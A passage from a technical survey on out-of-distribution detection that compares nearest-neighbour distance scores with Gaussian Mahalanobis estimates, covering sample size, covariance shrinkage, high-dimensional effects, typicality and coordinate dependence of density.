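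Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry show that the probability inside the ball varies from one training sample to another, with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√k of its mean when k is much smaller than n. This ratio is about 100% for k = 1, 32% for k = 10 and 3% for k = 1,000, in any number of dimensions. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true density, wherever that density is continuous and positive, if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies both conditions, but convergence can be extremely slow when the data has many dimensions.

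In practice, people choose k by trial. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. They used a validation method from Hendrycks and colleagues, which tests settings on artificial outliers such as noise and distorted images. So although the threshold requires only in-distribution data, their choice of k relied on a guess about what out-of-distribution data look like.

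These values of k are large relative to the size of the classes. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so a ball that contains 1,000 embeddings has to hold most of a class or parts of several. At k = 1,000, the kNN distance therefore reflects how far an input is from the bulk of the nearest class more than it reflects the input's immediate surroundings.

Much smaller values of k work better on other tasks. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, looked for unfamiliar objects in road photographs by comparing the embedding of each small area with a bank of 100,000 embeddings from training photographs. Performance was close to its best at k = 3 and declined for larger values. A large k may have hurt performance because road scenes contain many kinds of local detail, some of which may appear only a few times in the bank.

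### Keeping only part of the training set

The full ImageNet bank holds about 1.28 million embeddings. Sun and colleagues repeated their test with a random 1% of them, about 13 per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The average FPR95 over four OOD sets was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full bank. On a second network, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together, the average was 39.2% with the 1% sample and 38.5% with the full bank.

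This is because k/n stayed the same. In both cases the ball must capture about 0.08% of the training distribution, and a random sample has the same distribution as the full set. The ball around a given input therefore has about the same radius on average, and so the same blur. Only the noise differs, with the standard deviation of the probability inside the ball rising from 3% to 32% of its mean.

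When there are many dimensions, small differences in distance correspond to large differences in density. If the embeddings vary in 20 directions, an input with a kNN distance 20% larger than another's has an estimated density 38 times lower, since 1.2²⁰ is about 38. Noise of 32% in the density estimate seldom reverses such a ranking, though it would matter if ID and OOD inputs had similar densities.

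With 100 times as much data, the noise fell by a factor of ten, but the detector still accepted more than half of the OOD images. This suggests that many of those images lie about as close to the training embeddings as ordinary ImageNet images do, and that storing more of the same kind of training data would not increase their distance.

A small bank does not always work this well. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) measured the kNN distance's average AUROC over eight OOD sets, with different shares of ImageNet in the bank. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, a newer type of image model.

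| Network | 1% of ImageNet | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B | 44.8% | 37.0% | 77.8% |
| Swin-B | 83.6% | 71.4% | 85.9% |

If k does not shrink with the bank, the ball captures a larger share of the data, which could explain some of the loss. It would not explain why both transformers did worse with 10% than with 1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results on ViT-B to hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few stored points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. This can make OOD inputs seem close to the training data. But hubness alone doesn't explain why the same network did so much better with the full bank. Anyone who shrinks a bank should at least scale k with it and test the result on the network they are using.

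Galesso and colleagues also found that results improved with bank size and were still improving at a million embeddings, the largest random sample they tried. They compared random sampling with a coreset, a subset chosen step by step so that nearest-neighbour distances to it stay close to those for the full set. Earlier work on detecting defects in manufactured goods had found coresets far better than random samples. On road scenes, the best sampling method depended on the network and the bank size, and all of them did about equally well once the bank was large enough.

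A coreset also changes what the distance measures. A random sample keeps more points where the data are dense, so k/n still estimates a probability. Coreset selection tends to drop points that have close neighbours, which evens out the density. The distance to a coreset therefore measures how far an input is from any training data, and depends less on how common similar data are. This may be better for finding defects, because an uncommon product with no defects should pass.

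*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) edits the bank instead of shrinking it. It moves extreme training embeddings towards the centre, where most of the others lie, to keep a few extreme embeddings from distorting the distances.

### Other scores from the same neighbours

The name "kNN score" can mean either the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour or the average distance to all k. *Catalyst* (2026) defines it as the average, which Galesso and colleagues also used. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) traces the average to a 2002 paper by Angiulli and Pizzuti and treats both scores as weighted sums of the k distances, where equal weights give the average and putting all the weight on the largest gives the k-th distance. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo,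 2019) studies such scores through a more general quantity called distance-to-measure.

The choice of score seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues chose the best k separately for each score on ImageNet and got about the same accuracy. They preferred the k-th distance because it leads directly to a density estimate, which their optimality theorem relies on.

*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) lists a third score, the length of the average vector from the input to its neighbours. In the circle example with k = 2, the neighbours of the point at 50° lie on opposite sides of it, so the vectors mostly cancel and the score is 0.23, compared with a kNN distance of 0.68. This score is best at finding inputs outside a cluster, whose neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction. It can miss an input in a gap between clusters.

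Other variants use the class labels. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) tests a version that searches only among training examples of the predicted class. An aeroplane classified as a cat is then scored by its distance to the training cats, even if it is closer to another class. The paper also tests the trust score, which divides the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low value suggests that the prediction is wrong. But an input far from all the training data is about equally far from every class, so its ratio is close to 1 however remote it is.

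The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Suppose training embeddings are typically 0.1 apart in one class and 0.5 apart in another, and a new input in each class lies 0.4 from its nearest neighbours. The kNN distance is the same for both inputs, but the local outlier factor flags only the one in the first class, because it is unusually isolated for its surroundings.

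The local outlier factor did much worse than the kNN distance in a test by Sun and colleagues. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the contrastive loss, with k = 50 for both scores, the local outlier factor had an average FPR95 of 40.1% and the kNN distance 11.1%. Their AUROCs were closer, at 93.5% and 97.9%. The local outlier factor may do worse because contrastive training packs each class very tightly. A new ID image that lands slightly outside its class is then isolated relative to its neighbours, even though it is close to them in absolute terms.

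### Memory and time

The Gaussian estimate compresses the training set into class means and one covariance matrix, whose sizes do not depend on the number of training examples. The kNN estimate instead needs a stored reference set and usually a search index, which needs maintenance when the data change, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*.

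For ImageNet and a network with 2,048-dimensional embeddings, a full bank takes about 10 GB. Yang and colleagues report 105 MB for a 1% bank and 32 MB for the Mahalanobis distance. Once the embedding was available, scoring an image took them 0.34 milliseconds with the 1% bank and about 0.01 with the Mahalanobis distance.

Sun and colleagues got the opposite order when they timed the whole process, including the network. An image took 7.0 milliseconds with softmax confidence or a 1% bank, 10.3 with the full bank and 35.8 with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance need not be this slow. Computing it separately for each of 1,000 classes takes about 4 billion multiplications. Multiplying the embedding by a square root of Σ⁻¹, then taking Euclidean distances to class means transformed in the same way, takes about 6 million, compared with 26 million for a 1% bank and 2.6 billion for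 a full one.

Whether the extra time and memory matter depends on the network and the application. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* describes a demanding case, in which a program rotates and rescales each input to find the version that looks most typical, computing up to 60 scores per input. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, kNN scoring added 26% to the running time and the Mahalanobis distance added 5%. For a slower network that recognises three-dimensional shapes, kNN scoring added 4% and the Mahalanobis distance 5%. Memory was a bigger problem for the digit network, which took up 19 MB alone, 21 MB with the statistics for the Mahalanobis distance, and 230 MB with the kNN bank, even though the bank stored each number in 16 bits instead of the usual 32.

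Approximate search can reduce the search time. A typical method sorts the bank into groups in advance and searches only the groups closest to the input. It may miss some of the true neighbours, which makes the k-th distance too large if the method computes distances exactly. ID inputs can therefore look more anomalous than they are, so the threshold should come from ID inputs scored with the same search.

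The gain depends on the size of the bank. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) found that an approximate search took little time compared with running the network. But on the handwritten digits, *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* got no speed-up from faiss, a search library, and kept comparing each input with the whole bank. Sun and colleagues also used faiss, but with an index that checks every stored embedding, so even their 10.3 milliseconds per image was for an exact search of all of ImageNet.

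## How much data each estimate needs in many dimensions

The error of an estimate has two parts, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the estimate over all the training sets one might have drawn, and variance is how much the estimate changes from one training set to another. The Gaussian estimate assumes a shape and uses the data only to fit its centre and spread, so its variance is low once it has enough data. If the classes have some other shape, more data does not remove the bias. For a ring-shaped class, more embeddings would only place the mean more precisely in the empty middle. The kNN estimate can fit any smooth density, but it estimates the density at each point from nearby examples, and in many dimensions even a large training set has few of them.

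### Parameters and samples

A covariance matrix in D dimensions has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 coordinates, one tied covariance has 524,800 distinct entries, while separate covariances have about 525 million in total. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images provide about 1.3 billion coordinate values at this embedding size, which is about 2,500 per distinct entry of the tied covariance but only 2.5 per distinct entry of the separate ones.

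With too few samples, the covariance matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. The deviations of n samples from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. If a class has no more samples than there are coordinates, its fitted Gaussian therefore has zero width in at least one direction, and computing the Mahalanobis distance would require dividing by zero. As Ahuja and colleagues point out, a tied covariance avoids this if all the classes together have enough samples.

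A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which leaves the zero-width directions out of the sum, so deviations in those directions do not change an input's distance. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on a language model that sorts requests to a virtual assistant. They fine-tuned it on five examples of each of 12 kinds of request. The embeddings had 768 coordinates, so 60 examples left at least 709 directions without any variance, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests was 85.0%. When they computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples, using the same network, the AUROC rose to 98.9%. The embeddings already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, and the first score was lower because the covariance estimate was poor.

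Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, when the matrix was still singular. The distance apparently needed good estimates only in the directions that mattered for these requests.

### Why new inputs look too far away

An invertible covariance estimate can still be badly wrong. The distance uses the inverse of this estimate, and noise in the estimate makes the inverse too large on average. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its reciprocal averages (2 + 0.67)/2, or about 1.33, when the correct value is 1.

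For n samples from a D-dimensional Gaussian, the exact result is

average of Σ̂⁻¹ = n/(n − D − 2) × Σ⁻¹

where Σ̂ is the fitted covariance, Σ is the true one, and n is greater than D + 2. Error in the fitted mean adds a factor of 1 + 1/n. With the true mean and covariance, a new ID embedding has an expected squared distance of D, because each direction contributes 1. With the fitted ones,

expected squared distance of a new ID input = D × (n + 1)/(n − D − 2)

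An ImageNet class has about 1,281 training images. With 1,024 coordinates, estimating the mean and covariance from one class multiplies a new input's typical squared Mahalanobis distance by 1,282/255, from 1,024 to about 5,150. If all 1,000 classes share one covariance fitted to 1.28 million images, the squared distance is inflated by only about 0.2%.

This inflation does not affect the training embeddings. Their average squared distance is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of Σ̂⁻¹ and the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. That average is Σ̂, so the product is the identity matrix and the trace is exactly D. In the single-class example, a threshold that accepted 95% of the training embeddings would be about 1,060 and would flag practically every new ID input, so the threshold has to be set on held-out data.

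Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects for the average inflation but cannot remove the noise that the estimated covariance adds to the ranking. Suppose the true squared distance is 100 higher, on average, for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. With the true covariance, the standard deviation among ID inputs is 45 and the AUROC is about 93%. With a covariance fitted to 1,281 samples, the average difference and the standard deviation both grow to about 500, and the AUROC falls to about 75%.

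Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, observed the effect in simulations. They fitted a Gaussian to 5,000 samples with 2,000 coordinates, for which the formula predicts a typical unsquared distance of 58 for new inputs and 45 for training inputs. In the simulation, OOD inputs stood out only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 samples, a distance of 50 was enough. A covariance estimate designed to resist outliers widened the gap between training and new inputs.

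On a CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 coordinates and 5,000 training images per class, the difference in average distance between test and training images averaged 40.1 standard errors with separate covariances and 8.8 with a tied one. It averaged 8.9 for the Euclidean distance to the class mean, which requires no covariance. The gap that remains with a tied covariance therefore probably comes mostly from the network, because training pulls the embeddings of the training images towards their class means more strongly than those of new images.

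### Shrinkage and dropping directions

Shrinkage reduces the noise in a covariance matrix by mixing it with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α v I

Here v is the average eigenvalue of Σ̂, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue moves a fraction α of the way towards the average. This helps because sampling error tends to make the largest eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. With α = 0.1, a direction with no measured variance gets a tenth of the average variance, so the matrix becomes invertible. Shrinkage adds some bias, because it also reduces real differences in variance between directions.

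The table shows the AUROCs that Talur and colleagues measured on different sets of requests. "Diagonal" means they kept the variance of each coordinate and set all the covariances to zero.

| Kinds of request | Examples in total | Unmodified covariance | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| 12 | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
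| 150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 95.7% |

Shrinkage helps a lot with a few dozen examples but no longer helps by 1,500, about twice the number of coordinates. For the 12 kinds of request, it closed about two thirds of the gap between a covariance estimated from 60 examples and one estimated from 30,000. The Ledoit-Wolf method, which chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error in the covariance, gave almost the same results as fixing α at 0.1.

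The other standard remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Ahuja and colleagues kept enough directions to retain 99.5% of the variance, which sometimes removed 90% of the directions. If an ImageNet class had 102 coordinates instead of 1,024, the inflation from fitting its own covariance would be about 9% instead of fivefold. But PCA discards the directions with the least variance first, and these can be the ones that reveal OOD inputs, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found with house numbers.

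### Between one covariance and a thousand

A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids the choice between tied and separate covariances. In the version by Linderman and colleagues, each class has its own covariance, but the model expects it to resemble the tied one. The resulting estimate for class c is approximately

Σ_c = (m × tied covariance + n_c × the class's own covariance) / (m + n_c)

where n_c is the number of examples in the class. The model treats the class as if it had m additional examples whose spread matched the tied covariance. A very large m gives the tied model, and a small one gives nearly separate covariances. The fitting procedure learns m from the training data.

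Linderman and colleagues used this model, with tied covariances, to interpret the relative Mahalanobis distance as a comparison between the known classes and a new one. The hierarchical versions generalise that score and also allow for uncertainty about each covariance by replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution. Its heavier tails make a large distance count for less when the class has few examples.

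Linderman and colleagues also tried diagonal covariances, which reduce the number of covariance parameters for 1,000 classes and 1,024 coordinates from 525 million to about one million. They first rotated the embeddings to make the average class covariance diagonal, which made the simplification less drastic. The table gives their AUROCs on near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Training set | Images per class | Coordinates | Tied, near / far | Full, near / far | Diagonal, near / far |
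|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 89.8% / 92.4% | 90.6% / 93.5% | 89.1% / 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 80.2% / 83.0% | 79.2% / 81.2% | 79.2% / 82.9% |
| ImageNet | about 1,281 | 768 | 79.3% / 92.7% | 70.7% / 86.3% | 80.6% / 90.9% |

Full covariances helped only on CIFAR-10, which has about ten images per class for every coordinate. They did worst on ImageNet, where detection stopped improving once the embeddings had more than about 128 dimensions. CIFAR-100 has fewer images per coordinate than ImageNet, but full covariances hurt detection much less on it, so the number of samples alone cannot explain the results. Linderman and colleagues suspect that the prior also contributes, because a single number, m, controls how far the covariance can depart from the tied one in every direction.

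A version that also gave each class a single factor to scale all its variances reached 81.0% on near-OOD sets for ImageNet, compared with 80.0% for the relative distance. It did worse than the relative distance on far-OOD sets and on both CIFAR datasets. Letting covariances differ can help, but the gains so far are small and depend on the dataset.

### How slowly neighbours learn a density

The kNN estimate is roughly the average density inside the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour. If the density slopes steadily across the ball, the higher values on one side cancel the lower values on the other. What remains is the effect of curvature, which grows with the square of the radius. In d dimensions, the radius is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), so for a density with two derivatives

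bias ∝ (k/n)^(2/d) and standard deviation ∝ 1/√k

The bias and standard deviation shrink at the same rate when k grows in proportion to n^(4/(d+4)). The root-mean-square error, which combines them, then shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)).

| Estimate | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| kNN, 2 dimensions | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| kNN, 20 dimensions | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times as much |
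| kNN, 512 dimensions | n^(−1/258) | 2²⁵⁸ times as much, or about 5 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Gaussian of the correct form, any fixed dimension | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

No other method can do much better without stronger assumptions. Zhao and Lai (2020) proved in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* that, over a broad class of smooth densities, no estimator can guarantee that its largest error anywhere in the space shrinks faster than n^(−2/(d+4)). In two or more dimensions, the kNN estimate achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor if k grows as above. The result assumes that the slope and curvature of the density fade along with the density itself, as they do for a Gaussian, and that the regions of high density are not too spread out.

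If the density drops abruptly to zero at an unknown boundary, no estimator can make the largest error vanish, because a ball near the boundary includes empty space. The average error can still shrink, in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)). For densities with unlimited tails, the plain kNN estimate falls only as the distance to the power −d far from the data. Its total over all space is therefore infinite, whereas a true density totals 1, so its total error is infinite too. Zhao and Lai correct this by capping the radius and counting the points inside the capped ball.

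Even the guarantee about the largest error is of limited use for OOD detection, because it bounds only the absolute error. A detector has to rank inputs in sparse regions, where the density and its estimate are both tiny. The absolute error there is also tiny, so an estimate can satisfy the guarantee and still get the inputs' relative densities badly wrong.

### When distances lose contrast

Doubling the density around a point halves the volume needed to reach k neighbours, which multiplies the kNN distance by 2^(−1/d) in d dimensions. This shortens the distance by 29% in 2 dimensions, 3.4% in 20 dimensions, and 0.14% in 512 dimensions.

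Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the problem with 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions. A smaller cube that holds ten of them on average must have sides 99.6% as long, so the ten nearest neighbours are spread over nearly the whole space. They also cite Beyer and colleagues (1999), who showed that, under certain conditions, the difference between the nearest and farthest distances becomes negligible compared with the nearest distance as dimensions are added. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data.

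Nearest-neighbour distances can still rank inputs by density when contrast is low, because their random error shrinks too. With k = 50, the density estimate has a random error of about 14%, which corresponds to an error in the distance of 0.7% in 20 dimensions and 0.03% in 512. In both cases, doubling the density changes the distance by about five times the random error. Bias is the larger problem, since the density can vary enormously across a ball that covers much of the data.

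The effect of adding coordinates also depends on whether they differ between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose ID embeddings have independent coordinates with a variance of 1, and OOD embeddings are shifted by 0.5 in every coordinate. With 20 coordinates, the shift adds 5 to the average squared distance between an OOD and an ID embedding, while the squared distance between two ID embeddings has a standard deviation of about 13. With 512 coordinates, the shift adds 128 and the standard deviation is 64, so the separation rises from 0.4 to 2 standard deviations. If only the first 20 coordinates shift, the other 492 add only noise, and the separation falls to 0.08 standard deviations.

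Ghosal and colleagues prove that the difference in average estimated density between in-distribution and out-of-distribution regions is at least the true difference minus an error term that contains (k/n)^(1/d). With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and k = 1,000, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.70 in 20 dimensions and 0.99 in 512. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so it does not prove that detection fails in 512 dimensions. Removing dimensions lowers (k/n)^(1/d), but it can also reduce the true difference if those dimensions contained useful information.

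They then trained networks to predict each class from only a subset of the features. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average FPR95 of the kNN distance from 47.2% to 31.3%. This training method also changed the embeddings, so the lower dimension may not explain all of the improvement.

### Why nearest neighbours can still work

The number of coordinates may greatly overstate how much data an estimate needs, because the data may vary locally in far fewer directions. The number of these directions is called the intrinsic dimension. If 512-dimensional embeddings lie on a curved 20-dimensional surface, a small ball of radius r around one of them contains a share of the data proportional to r²⁰, not r⁵¹². Neighbours are then much closer than the number of coordinates suggests.

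The kNN distance benefits from a low intrinsic dimension even when that dimension is unknown. *Non-Parametric Inference Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) shows that the expected distance to the k-th neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d) for a fixed k, where d is the local intrinsic dimension. This also helps kNN regression, which predicts a value by averaging those of the neighbours. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proves that how fast kNN regression learns depends on the intrinsic dimension near the input, and *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a similar result for the largest error anywhere on a smooth surface. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) has a corresponding result for a density estimate that uses neighbourhoods of a fixed size.

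Data on a 20-dimensional surface occupy no volume in 512 dimensions, so their density per unit of 512-dimensional volume is infinite on the surface and zero elsewhere. Density therefore needs a different definition. Kendrick (2025), in *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets*, uses the intrinsic dimension (here 20) in the formula instead of the full dimension (here 512). A detector that uses only the kNN distance doesn't need this correction.

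A low intrinsic dimension only partly solves the problem. Even in 20 dimensions, halving the error in the density estimate takes 4,096 times as much data. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) found that the quality of approximate neighbour search can already fall at 32 dimensions, which is within the range measured for real embeddings. Classes may also differ in intrinsic dimension. Neighbours tend to be farther apart in a class that varies in more directions, so its ordinary members can look anomalous compared with those of a class that varies in fewer.

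Detection also needs only a ranking that puts OOD inputs above ID inputs, not an accurate density. Ranking can be easy if OOD inputs lie off the surface. Suppose the surface is nearly flat, and ID inputs typically have a kNN distance of 1. An OOD input 0.5 above a typical part of the surface has a kNN distance of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. On a 20-dimensional surface, an ID input would need about one-ninth of the usual density to have the same kNN distance.

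Gu and colleagues give a more general argument for ranking. They prove that the kNN distance from a point approaches the radius of the ball around it that contains a fixed share of the distribution. The convergence rate depends on the number of dimensions d roughly through d/n, and d does not appear in the exponent. The proof assumes that this share keeps growing as the ball expands, which fails if the edge of the ball lies in an empty gap, as it did for the point at 92° in the circle example.

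They also show that if normal points and anomalies occupy separate regions, and normal data thin out only towards the edge of theirs, every normal point far enough inside gets a smaller distance than every anomaly. Ranking mistakes then occur only near the edge. The gap between the regions must be larger than the typical spacing between neighbours inside the normal region, and that spacing shrinks slowly as data are added. On a 20-dimensional surface, 100 times as much data reduces it by only 21%. The theorem does not cover near-OOD inputs that overlap with ID inputs.

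False alarms are easier to control than missed OOD inputs. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015) learns a ranking from kNN distances and proves a bound on its false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs gives similar control for any score. With 10,000 such inputs, the share of new ID inputs flagged will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%, whatever the dimension. A poor estimate therefore mainly makes the detector miss more OOD inputs.

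### What would favour each estimate

If this theory describes real networks, the tied Gaussian should have the advantage when classes are roughly ellipsoidal, with similar covariances and few examples each. It should also do well when OOD inputs deviate in directions where the training data barely vary, because Euclidean neighbours give those directions no extra weight. As the training set shrinks, estimates of separate covariances should get worse long before the estimate of a tied one. The tied estimate should get worse once the total number of examples is no longer much larger than the number of coordinates.

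The Mahalanobis distance can fail even when the data are Gaussian, if the covariance estimate is too noisy. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance in 2,000 dimensions. With 1,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor, which is based on neighbours, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 per class, the Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well as the local outlier factor. The simulation favoured the neighbour method because its Euclidean distance suits uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance had to estimate that structure from the data.

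The kNN distance should have the advantage when classes are curved, are split into several clusters or differ in covariance, provided that the intrinsic dimension is low and OOD inputs lie farther from the data than ID neighbours usually lie from one another. This advantage should shrink if a change to the embeddings makes the classes more Gaussian. More training data of the same kind should improve the kNN distance only slowly. If the network maps OOD inputs into the middle of the ID embeddings, both estimates should fail on the same inputs, and no amount of ID training data should help.

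## Why high density does not make an input typical

Even with the exact density of the training embeddings, a density threshold could detect OOD inputs poorly, for three reasons. In high dimensions, the point of highest density is very unlike a typical sample. Changing the coordinates can change how points rank by density. The best test for OOD inputs also depends on the density of the OOD inputs, and the training data contain no OOD inputs from which to estimate it.

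### The empty centre of a Gaussian

For a Gaussian with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance between a sample and the mean is usually close to 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. The mean has a squared distance of 0, more than 22 standard deviations below that. The density at the mean is e⁵¹², or about 10²²², times the density at an ordinary sample, but samples almost never fall near the mean.

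In high dimensions, few samples fall near the mean of a Gaussian, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. For a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the probability of landing at a distance r from the mean is the density there times the volume of a thin shell of radius r. The density falls as e^(−r²/2), but the shell's volume grows as r¹⁰²³, so their product peaks at a radius of about 32. In D dimensions, samples typically lie about √D from the mean. The share that lies within half that distance falls from 22% in two dimensions to about one in 3,600 in 20 dimensions and fewer than one in 10⁴² in 1,024 dimensions.

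The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Its formal definition uses the log-density. A point x belongs to the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p over samples from the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. For the Gaussian above, the left-hand side is half the difference between the squared distance and 1,024, ignoring its sign. The typical set is therefore a shell around the mean that leaves out the mean itself.

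This suggests a two-sided test, which flags inputs that are too close to the mean or too far from it. To accept 95% of samples, a one-sided test accepts squared distances up to 1,100, and a two-sided test accepts those between 937 and 1,115. If OOD inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 in each coordinate, their squared distances cluster around 829. The one-sided test accepts practically all of them, and its AUROC is below 0.1% because it ranks almost every OOD input as more typical than almost every ID input. The two-sided test flags 99.8% of the OOD inputs, but it misses inputs with squared distances between 1,100 and 1,115, which the one-sided test flags.

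The brain recordings without low frequencies may be a real example of this. They tended to lie closer to the class means than intact recordings did.

The kNN distance has the same weakness. Among a million samples from this Gaussian, the nearest neighbour of a new sample is typically about 41 away, while the nearest neighbour of the mean is only about 29 away. A detector that flags large kNN distances would rate the mean as more typical than any real sample.

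### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Interest in typicality grew out of the puzzling finding that generative models, which learn the density of images, can assign higher density to images unlike their training data than to images like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10. They measured each test image's density in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a house-number photograph was typically about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single colour had an even higher density, at 0.59 bits.

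Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow did not remove it. But when the datasets were swapped, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. They approximated the log-density of a simplified version of Glow with a quadratic function around the shared mean. This function curves downwards, so images closer to the mean get a higher density on average. As a check, they made images greyer, which moves pixel values towards the middle of their range, and the density rose. The house numbers therefore resemble the OOD inputs with a standard deviation of 0.9.

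The model trained on CIFAR-10 also never generated anything that looked like a house number. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the house numbers lie in a region of high density outside the typical set. Their test averages −log p over a batch of images and compares the result with the average over the training set. It flags the batch if the difference is larger than in 99% of batches drawn from held-out ID images. The table shows the share of OOD batches flagged. The test flagged at most 2% of ID batches in these experiments.

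| Glow trained on | Tested on | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A detector usually has to classify one input at a time. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test missed more than half of the house-number images even in pairs, and it would presumably miss more of them individually, because there would be no second image to average out the noise. The test is therefore much better at detecting a change in a whole stream of inputs than at picking out one odd input.

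Larger batches do not always help. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, it gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same log-densities as the faces, and the test could not separate them reliably at any batch size. The test reduces each input to one number, so it cannot detect OOD inputs whose number is typical of the training data. In the 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, the point (32, 0, 0, …, 0) has a squared distance of exactly 1,024 from the mean, so the test accepts it as typical. But its first coordinate is 32 standard deviations from the mean, and only about one sample in 500,000 has any coordinate more than 6 standard deviations away.

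A second test could check for extreme coordinates, and a third for too many zeros. Li and colleagues point out that different notions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

### Coordinates can reverse the ranking

If z = f(x) is an invertible change of variable, the density of z is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

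Suppose x is a waiting time in minutes with density e^(−x), so short waits have the highest density. Recording the same wait as u = 1 − e^(−x) gives a density of 1 everywhere, while recording it as z = 1 − e^(−2x) gives a density of e^x/2.

| Wait | Density of x | Density of u | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 minutes | 0.90 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 minute | 0.37 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 3 minutes | 0.05 | 1 | 10.04 |

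When the waits are expressed as u, they all have the same density, so density ranks none as more typical than another. When they are expressed as z, the ranking is reversed, and a density threshold would flag the shortest waits. The waits are the same in either case, and 5% of them still exceed three minutes.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that for almost any distribution with positive density, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make each input's density equal to its score. The change needs to alter only one coordinate. Because it loses no information about the input, they argue that a sound method, given unlimited data, should give the same result in any coordinates.

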